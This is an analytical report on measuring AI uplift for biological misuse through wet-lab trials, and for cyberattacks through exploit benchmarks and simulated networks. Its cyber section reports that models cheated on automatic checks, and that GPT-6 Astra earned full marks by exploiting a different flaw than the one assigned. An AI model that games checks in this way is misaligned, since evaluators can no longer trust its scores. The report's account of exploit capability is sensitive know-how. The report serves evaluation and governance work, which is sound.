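Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks other than the warm-up into steps and compared how far people got. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the last step of assembling DNA. Active Site's own summary gives the count as 16 of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead for several steps. The list of steps also uses an easier marker for virus production than the registered milestone, on which the groups had tied. An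 analysis that avoids the overlap between steps by using only the furthest step each person reached put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

Records of how participants used the models help explain the small effect. In the DNA task, participants with models asked for materials sooner but were about as likely as the others to ask for the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants who used the models more did not succeed more often at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

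### What people had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, mainly because they expected far more novices to succeed even without AI. The groups were small, so the ranking could be partly luck.

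The median forecasts imply a gain of 15 percentage points. The confidence interval for the actual difference is wide, running from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, but it excludes the typical forecast.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, now knowing the trial's results, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled their original estimate of 0.3%, as one would expect if they think laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

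### How low success rates weakened the trial

Hong and colleagues had been even more optimistic than the forecasters when they designed the trial. Statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, depends on how many people succeed as well as on how many take part. They used pilot simulations to set the size of the trial, assuming that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a one-sided test a 90% chance of detecting the difference. They could have expected around 14 successes in the group without models and 31 in the group with them, but they got five and four.

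| Core task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models | Actual, internet only | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The designers were almost right about how well participants would do at cell culture without models, but the other two tasks proved much harder than expected. Models helped most with cell culture and least with assembling DNA, the reverse of what the designers expected.

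The completion rate would have been even lower if success at one task had been independent of success at another. Among people with only the internet, 14 succeeded at assembling DNA and nine at virus production, which was open only to those who had already succeeded at cell culture. If these successes had been unrelated, fewer than two people would be expected to manage both, but five did, which is direct evidence that the same people tend to succeed repeatedly.

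With so few successes, luck can easily decide which group comes out ahead. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Anyone planning a repeat can use the 6.6% success rate to work out how many people it would need. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

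n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without models and p₂ the rate with them. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to a power of 80%. Squaring their sum gives 7.84.

For a doubling, p₁ is 0.066 and p₂ is 0.132. The part in square brackets is 0.0616 + 0.1146, or 0.1762, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.066², or 0.004356. To detect a doubling, the trial therefore needs 7.84 × 0.1762 ÷ 0.004356, or about 317 people per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. For a rise of 15 percentage points, the squared difference is about five times as large, and around 80 people per group are enough.

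| Effect to detect | Success rate with models | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32 times (the post-hoc estimate) | 8.7% | about 2,480 |
| 1.5 times | 9.9% | about 1,090 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | about 317 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | about 99 |
| 15 percentage points | 21.6% | about 80 |

Active Site's trial was thus about the right size to detect a jump of 15 percentage points, but far too small to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Among a thousand people who tried, such a doubling would mean 66 more successes.

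Another way to gain statistical power is to make success more common. If 30% of people could finish without a model, about 40 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. An easier task would raise the success rate but would resemble the real work less. Giving participants more time would also help, but it would make the trial longer and more expensive. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials, or larger pilot studies to estimate a realistic success rate before fixing the design.

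### The pilot at Los Alamos

By contrast, the task was too easy in a smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and the other five could use only the internet. Over about three days they tried to get harmless bacteria to make a precursor of insulin.

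Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After second attempts, the group with ChatGPT had four successes. The paper reports one additional success for the other group, which would make two, but gives the total as three. An expert also helped participants who were stuck, so the final totals do not show what either group could do without that help.

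Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that too many people could complete the task without AI. They recommend tasks that hardly anyone can finish without it, so that a trial can measure any uplift. Active Site's core tasks met this condition, but hardly anyone finished them with AI either, so the trial lost most of its statistical power. A good task must be one that people rarely finish without a model but could plausibly finish with one, and designers may not know whether a task meets both conditions until the trial is over.

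The Los Alamos researchers also recommend dividing the work into segments that every participant attempts, even after failing the previous one. Active Site did this only partly, because people who failed at cell culture did not get to try virus production. A fully segmented trial would show more clearly which skills a model improves.

Their most contentious advice is to abandon statistical power and formal hypothesis tests in uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. They prefer detailed records of what participants do. Close observation did produce useful findings. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT with audio and video often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Such observations can explain why a model helped or failed to help, but they cannot show whether models raise the success rate by half, and a misuse claim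 usually depends on a number like that. Random assignment deals with variation between people well enough if the groups are large, but groups of five are too small.

### Cost, timing and later trials

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to an account on METR's site by someone who helped run the trial. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so laboratory trials are not unusually expensive. He thinks finding people who can organise them is harder than funding them. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year.

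The other difficulty is speed. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the trial's sessions alone lasted eight weeks. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the sessions ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. The results appeared almost six months later, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which no participant had used.

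The METR account proposes running trials about every six months, each covering several models, and using benchmarks to check individual releases in between. The trials would show how well benchmark scores predict what people can do. Active Site took nearly eight months from the first session to publication, so trials on this schedule would have to overlap unless the organisers worked faster. Active Site also gave everyone in one group access to all the models. Adding another model to such a group is easy, but measuring how much each model helps would require a separate group for each.

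The proposal depends on companies being able to correct their mistakes. If a trial finds worrying uplift from a model that runs on a company's own servers, the company can tighten its safeguards, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. According to the account itself, a twice-yearly trial would come too late for such releases and for cases where even a few months of misuse would be intolerable.

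No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. In September, Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

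The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported more worrying findings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, a December 2025 article on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This figure is for writing a protocol, not carrying one out. AISI also said that its internal studies had found that novices with access to models could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This second finding is compatible with Active Site's results, since four of its novices with models completed all the core tasks, but it would be evidence of uplift only if similar people without a model succeeded less often.

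No one appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts either, and experts matter most for the thresholds on novel weapons. The METR account calls for pilot studies to begin now, because these trials will be much harder to run. Expert teams are more difficult to recruit than students. Success is also harder to define when the task is to make something new, because there is no established procedure to compare it with, and research on dangerous possibilities needs closer supervision. Active Site's trial provides little evidence about whether a model could help an expert with the parts that remain difficult, because its participants spent much of their time learning techniques that an expert already knows.

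## Reading a null or small result

A null result means a study found no statistically significant difference, which doesn't prove there is none. Active Site's main outcome rests on the nine people who completed all the core tasks, four of the 77 novices with AI models and five of the 76 with only the internet. The median forecasts were a 12% success rate without models and 27% with them, which implied that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25. The nine successes fit "no effect" better than they fit that forecast, and a short calculation shows by how much.

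The calculation treats successes as rare and takes the total of nine as given. If models make no difference, the chance that any one success came from the group with models is 77 ÷ 153, or 50.3%. If models multiply the success rate by 2.25, the chance is (2.25 × 77) ÷ (2.25 × 77 + 76), or 69.5%. Call this chance p. The probability that exactly four of the nine successes came from the group with models is:

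126 × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁵

Here 126 is the number of ways to pick four people out of nine. The probability of the actual split is 24.4% if models make no difference and 7.8% if they multiply the success rate by 2.25, as forecast, so the split is about three times as likely under no effect as under the forecast.

A likelihood ratio of three to one in favour of no effect over the forecast is weak evidence. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now assign a probability of about 76% to no effect. Someone who started at four to one in favour of the forecast should still lean slightly towards it. If one of the five successes in the internet-only group had occurred in the other group instead, the ratio would have been 1.4 to 1.

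| True effect of models on the success rate | Chance of the actual split | How many times likelier the split is with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 1 |
| 1.5 times | 16.4% | 1.5 |
| 2.25 times (the forecast) | 7.8% | 3.2 |
| 3 times | 3.8% | 6.5 |
| 5 times | 0.7% | 33 |

The forecasts were much further off on the total number of successes. With success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a trial of this size would produce about 30 successes on average, and nine or fewer only about once in a million times. (This treats the median forecasts as one firm prediction, though individual forecasters disagreed widely.) The forecast could be corrected either by keeping the 2.25-fold effect and lowering the rates to 3.6% and 8.1%, or by dropping the effect and giving everybody the same rate, 5.9%. The second correction fits better, but only by the same factor of three.

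This is why the trial's two confidence intervals seem to conflict over the forecast. The interval for the difference between the groups excludes the forecast gain of 15 percentage points, while the interval for the risk ratio (0.24 to 2.62) includes the forecast ratio of 2.25. With so few successes, a gain of 15 points is not credible, but models could still have more than doubled a very low rate. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's plain-language summary from Active Site, gives a slightly narrower range for the average novice, 0.69 to 2.4, which also includes the forecast ratio.

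Both intervals account only for chance variation among similar people doing the same tasks with the same models. They don't show what stopped the novices, whether experts would have gained more, or whether better models would have helped, so people who accept the same numbers can interpret them very differently.

### The case that the danger was overstated

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) set out the sceptical reading before the trial, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the research available at the end of 2024 and found no study comparing a language model with the internet that had shown a statistically significant gain. They argued that even a real gain in information would affect only an early stage of an attack. An attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, and they cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary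 skills and access. They concluded that popular concerns were "not supported by the available scientific evidence", and asked for realistic tests with clear controls and for analysis of the whole chain from intention to harm.

Active Site's trial had much of what they had asked for in a test, and its result was closer to their view than to the forecasters'. Models that outscored experts on benchmarks gave novices no clear advantage in finishing the work. The trial collaborator whose account METR (2026) published accepts that the risk from models of that time was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar pattern in legitimate science, citing a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. That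 report is weaker evidence, because even good advice doesn't make cells grow faster.

The studies behind the 2024 argument were too small to rule out a moderate gain. The argument also combines the claim that the models of the time added little danger with the claim that the main barrier is hands-on skill. The trial supports the first claim for mid-2025, but testing the second requires knowing why the novices failed.

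### Where the DNA task went wrong

In the original analysis of the DNA-assembly task, most failures seemed to come from a lack of hands-on skill. Of the 60 people with models who asked for materials, 56 were counted as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so the other 44 had apparently planned correctly but failed at the lab work.

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis based on the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Many people who had supposedly asked for the right pieces of DNA had asked for a mix of right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left only 29 people, not 56, who had reached a point where their hands-on work could succeed. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded.

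Of the 48 people who asked for materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, and the other 17 had a workable one. Choosing the pieces is computer work and needs no manual skill. The models of mid-2025 often got it wrong, and beginners could not easily notice the mistakes.

Nobody can know how the 31 would have done with a correct plan. People who choose the right pieces may also be more careful at the bench, so 41% is probably too high an estimate for the 31. The group would have had between 12 successes, if all 31 had still failed, and about 25, if they had succeeded at the same rate as the 29. Twenty-five successes would be 32% of the group, compared with 18% in the group that had only the internet.

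Rodriguez and colleagues also compared 2025 models with 2026 models. The newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most, and they handled badly written prompts much better, which matters because beginners write many of them. The team concludes that a future trial could find greater uplift.

The reanalysis weakens the skill explanation, because about two-thirds of the failures it seemed to explain began with a wrong plan, but it doesn't prove that newer models would help. A correct answer in a researcher's test leads to uplift only if a novice asks the question, acts on the answer and then does better than someone without a model. Fourteen people succeeded at the same task with only the internet, so some of the better advice would go to people who didn't need it. Anyone who got further would still have to complete the other core tasks.

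Newer models also have limited laboratory judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics records and asked AI agents to choose the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to do so. The scoring rewards agreement with the laboratory's actual decision, which may not always have been the only good choice. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in its test of everyday laboratory data but still has weaknesses.

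Another explanation is that participants used the models poorly. Over the eight weeks, their use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between heavier use and success at cell culture, and took this as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of AI help and the outcome. But this null result also has a wide interval (odds ratio 1.39, range 0.71 to 2.73), so heavier use might have helped a good deal.

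For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei, Hong and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift in someone who had never used AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another said that studies often confuse how well people use AI today with how well they would use a newly launched model after a few years of practice. Active Site's trial addresses how well people use AI today, but a company about to release an open-weight model, which it can never recall, needs to know how well people would use it after those years of practice.

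### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Hong and colleagues suggest that their result is partly due to tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but find hard to write down or teach. Keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. This would fit with both groups naming YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, published by SecureBio in October 2026, object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long each takes to learn:

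| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement, at the bottom of the table, is a real barrier to novices. But they say the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. They point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

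The trial offers some support to both sides. Cell culture supposedly depends heavily on tacit skill, yet 55% of novices with only the internet managed it, but only 7% of that group completed all three core tasks. The sessions totaled 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. By Jia and colleagues' estimates, that is enough to learn manual techniques without supervision but barely enough for the next two rows of the table. Both sides should therefore have expected low completion rates after eight weeks.

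The figures on degrees and competitions are less persuasive, because students usually have teachers and teammates. The novices in the trial had neither, nor would a person working alone in secret. The most important part of the argument is the claim that the simplest path needs only basic skills, and outsiders can't check it because nobody should publish the details. A longer trial could test the rest of the argument. If many more unsupervised novices had finished after five months than after two, that would suggest that a lack of basic skill delays people more than it stops them.

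### Novices and experts

Some people accept the trial's result but think that experts matter more than novices. An expert can recognise a wrong answer, ask a precise question and already do the physical work. Hong and colleagues offer this as a possible reason that trained scientists have reported gains from working with AI, while the novices in their trial showed little gain. The LabBench hints also suggest that experts could benefit more, since an expert is most likely to know what hint to give.

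Chan and colleagues also consider insiders, who may be able to bypass the checks and monitoring that would stop an outsider, so safeguards on the model do less to contain them.

There is little evidence on experts. In Anthropic's written trial, biologists with PhD-level training scored much higher with a model, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable. Active Site's trial included only beginners, so it can't show how much models help experts. Within that narrow range of skill, the effect of models on cell culture did not vary significantly with prior biology experience.

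A better design would recruit people at several skill levels and measure uplift at each level. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a cyber trial of this kind, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute. The trial gave half of its 157 participants access to AI tools and was designed to compare uplift across skill levels. Chan and colleagues want biological studies to report uplift separately for each group of users.

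Uplift among novices would increase the number of people capable of an attack, while uplift among experts would mostly change what a much smaller group could do and how quickly. A null result for novices is therefore reassuring about how many people could carry out an attack, but it is little evidence about what experts could do with AI assistance.

### Whether any result would change minds

These alternative explanations can make the misuse claim look impossible to refute. If novices gain nothing, a believer can answer that experts are the real danger. If experts gain little, the believer can say that the models were too old, and if newer models do no better, that the participants used them badly.

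Part of this charge is wrong, because the concern about experts came before the null result. OpenAI recruited 50 experts for its written trial in early 2024, and its framework had a threshold covering experts two months before Active Site's sessions began. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also rightly points out that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on others. But the overall estimate of risk should still fall. Suppose someone attributes 60% of the risk to novices and 40% to experts, and a trial convinces them that the risk from novices is half what they had thought. Their total should fall by 30%. If it stays the same, they have implicitly raised their estimate of the risk from experts by the same amount.

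The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues give a rough test of whether people behave this way. After seeing the trial's results, 65 of them gave a new estimate of the risk of a very large outbreak. The 15 who had predicted the trial best had less reason to change their estimates, and six of them lowered theirs. Among the other 50, whose predictions had been less accurate, 20 lowered their estimates, 22 left them unchanged and eight raised them. Most of these 50 therefore did not lower their estimates, which gives the charge some support. However, the question also covered laboratory accidents, which may have nothing to do with chatbots. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, so the trial was not the only influence on them.

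The objection that a study's models were too old is harder to test, because new models come out so quickly that it will always be true. It becomes testable only when someone names the newer models and predicts how they will perform before they are tested.

Sceptics can also find reasons to dismiss a positive result. A blog post called *Novice Uplift?* responded to the 4.16-fold result from Zhang and colleagues by pointing out that accuracy rose only from 5% to 17%, that absolute competence remained low and that nobody worked in an actual laboratory. These points are correct, but a critic can always object that a computer study wasn't done in a laboratory, that the organisers of a laboratory study supplied the materials or, whatever the study, that nobody was harmed.

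Peppin and colleagues ask for evidence about the whole chain from intention to weapon. Analysing every stage is sensible, but no ethical experiment could take participants through all of them. If only such an experiment would count, the sceptical position would be as impossible to refute as the believer's. Researchers can meet Peppin and colleagues' other request, for realistic tests with clear controls.

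Parry and colleagues' survey is the closest thing to a prior commitment. They asked forecasters how hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial would change their estimates. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded and 1.3% if 50% did. Forecasters who said in advance which results would worry them would find it awkward to dismiss those results later.

The two sides could make more specific predictions about a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Someone who thinks hands-on skill is the barrier should predict that success at assembling DNA will stay near 18% in both groups, even if the models now give correct advice. Someone who thinks the older models' advice was the problem should predict a clear rise in the group with models, perhaps to 35%. A trial with about 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If no rise appeared,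 people who had expected one could still worry about models helping experts, but they should stop citing better advice as a reason to worry about novices in the laboratory. A clear rise should lead the other side to give up the claim that novices lack the bench skill to benefit from the models' advice.

People who worry mainly about experts need to commit to a different test, because a trial with novices can't test their view. They could name a harmless research problem, the kind of specialist who would attempt it, and the smallest improvement in quality or speed that would matter. They should then accept that a large enough trial finding less improvement than that would count against their view. For now, their view is the least tested.

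Romero-Severson and colleagues question the need for such definite answers, because regulators and designers don't yet use uplift studies for "go/no-go" decisions. This may be true of regulators, but companies do make such decisions, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

### Flaws that hide or exaggerate an effect

Some of the problems that Paskov and colleagues describe tend to hide a real effect. For example, members of the control group may secretly use AI or learn from people who have it. Active Site took precautions against this, including separate rooms for the two groups, so it is unlikely to explain the null result.

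Other problems can bias the result in either direction. Participants who expect a lot from a model may try harder, and disappointed ones may give up. A company may also change a model during a study without announcing it. One interviewee noticed the same model starting to refuse more requests, which could make uplift look smaller than it was at the start.

Comparing people who use a new model with a control group can hide a growing danger. As AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and software, a realistic control group becomes more capable. The measured uplift from a new model may then shrink even though both groups can do more. An interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A report on uplift should therefore also give each group's absolute success rate.

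Readers can just as easily make too much of a positive result. In an early exercise that Peppin and colleagues describe, groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible". The exercise did not compare the chatbots with the internet, so it could not show that the chatbots had added anything.

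Some later studies report little statistical detail. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies, lists the ratios from Anthropic's 2025 written trial (2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4) as purely descriptive. It also lists an Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift and reported no statistical method. If the eight were split evenly into two groups, the difference would have been statistically significant only if everyone in one group succeeded and everyone in the other failed, so this null result is very weak evidence against uplift.

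Subgroup results can also mislead, because an association can be significant in one group and not in another even when it is about the same size in both. In Active Site's trial, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning did significantly better at cell culture if they had only the internet (odds ratio 1.95, P = 0.020). In the group with models, the association was almost the same size but not significant (odds ratio 1.84, P = 0.075). A direct test found no sign that the association differed between the groups (P = 0.90), so these results don't show that models made up for weaker reasoning.

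*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns against overstating the results of small studies. It also notes that AI company employees, who may be used as participants because they are easy to recruit, can be more technically sophisticated than many of the attackers they represent.

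### Publication and funding

The published studies are an incomplete record. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees. Nine had been published, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Seven of the 16 dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. The true share of studies that go unpublished may be higher, since only one person from an AI company agreed to an interview.

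Alarming results in this field may go unpublished because publishing them could help an attacker or embarrass the company that paid for the work. Disappointing null results may go unpublished too, which is the usual worry in medicine, so readers can't assume that the missing studies favour either side. Published accounts can also leave out basic facts. One interviewee complained that companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

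Active Site has been more open than most. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risk, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues write that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. An AI developer might welcome a null result and a biosecurity funder might prefer a worrying one, so the funders' interests probably differed. Fixing the main outcome in advance and assessing samples blind also left little room to adjust the result. The board's power over publication is a greater concern for future trials, because readers might not learn of a trial whose publication it had blocked.

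Some of the people debating what the results mean also have a stake in the answer. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* has co-authors who worked at Cohere and Mistral, which develop AI models and could benefit from lighter rules. SecureBio exists to study catastrophic biological risk, and its staff wrote both the reanalysis and the essay against the tacit-knowledge barrier. The count of 29 workable plans is the easiest of these contributions to check, because anyone with access to the notebooks can repeat it. Active Site could settle part of the argument by having people without a stake in it recount the workable plans in the notebooks of both groups, including the novices who had only the internet.

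## Testing claims about cyberattacks

Researchers can test cyber claims more directly than biological ones because the whole task takes place on computers. A program can check whether an attack worked, for example by seeing whether the model retrieved a secret string from a protected machine, so nobody has to grade a written plan or wait for cells to grow. The model can also do the work itself, so a tester can start the same attack ten times from identical copies of a network. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, whereas AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reported that one run with a large computing budget cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

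Automatic checks record a success when the model obtains the secret string, even if it broke the rules to get it, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers also choose the target, give the model its goal and usually switch off the company's safeguards. The results therefore don't show whether a criminal could get the same help, whether a real organisation would notice the attack or how much damage would follow. A model's own score also doesn't measure uplift.

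### How the tests produce scores

The simplest tests are single challenges, often called capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model exploits one weakness in a small, self-contained system to find a hidden string. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a set of 285 difficult challenges. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%. These scores are easy to compare, but a real attacker has to carry out many steps in sequence and doesn't know in advance that a solution exists.

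Other benchmarks test whether a model can write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can find flaws. The benchmark has 16 checkpoints in five levels. At the lowest level, the model only has to make the faulty code run. Higher levels require it to make the program misbehave and then to gain increasing control over the computer's memory. At the top level, it must run code of its own choosing, which is a full exploit. A program checks each result using values that change every time, so a model can't pass by printing the expected answer.

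Lee and Brumley designed the levels because many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success, and crashing a program is much easier than taking it over. But partial credit makes a percentage score harder to interpret. OpenAI gives a model full marks for a flaw if any attempt reaches the top level. Otherwise, the model earns the share of the 16 checkpoints that it reached. A model that fully exploited 20 of 41 flaws and reached half the checkpoints on the rest would score 74%, although it had fully exploited only 49%.

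Testers use a cyber range, a simulated network, to check whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and has to reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Testers usually report both the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reach the end. Both are useful because an average of 16 steps could mean every attempt stalled halfway, or half of them finished and the rest failed immediately.

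### Results from 2025 to late 2026

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level single challenges. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed them in 73% of attempts, using up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones". In all the results below, models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

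| Model | Attempts that finished "The Last Ones" | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the May results. It also reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the July results. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones", and the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed it in one of ten attempts.

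Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would still produce a gap as large as three successes versus six about 37% of the time. Even a model that fails all ten attempts could have a true success rate as high as 26%. The rise from no completions to six or seven out of ten is much harder to attribute to luck.

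Scores on ExploitBench rose faster still:

| Model | Attempts at each flaw | Flaws fully exploited, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 18 |
| Most capable models, July 2026 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5 | 41 |

Lee and Brumley's cost figures suggest what such a capability might be worth to an attacker. Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 on average, so three runs at each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000. That is roughly $1,400 for each flaw the model fully exploited, including the cost of failed runs. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind.

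Astra's perfect score probably overstates its ability. OpenAI thinks the model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but got full marks from the automatic check by exploiting a different one it recalled in the same old software. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this test, Astra wrote full exploits much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

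noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, describes a drop from 100% on the original benchmark to 39% on the newer one. The two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the lower figure can't be a simple count of flaws exploited, so it must average over repeated attempts or include partial credit. The 100% counts the best of five attempts at each flaw. Some of the drop may therefore come from the scoring, and the figures alone don't show how much of it comes from Astra having seen the older flaws before.

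### How a limit turns success into failure

Every test of this kind stops the model at some point, and the choice of that point can decide the result. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could complete "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded every attempt as a failure, even by models that finish most attempts when they have 100 million. The average number of steps that Mythos Preview completed was still rising at 100 million tokens, so its score is a minimum estimate of its ability.

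In AISI's single challenges, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, which would be a gain of about five points per doubling. A company deciding whether a model has passed a danger threshold could reach opposite decisions depending on which figure it used.

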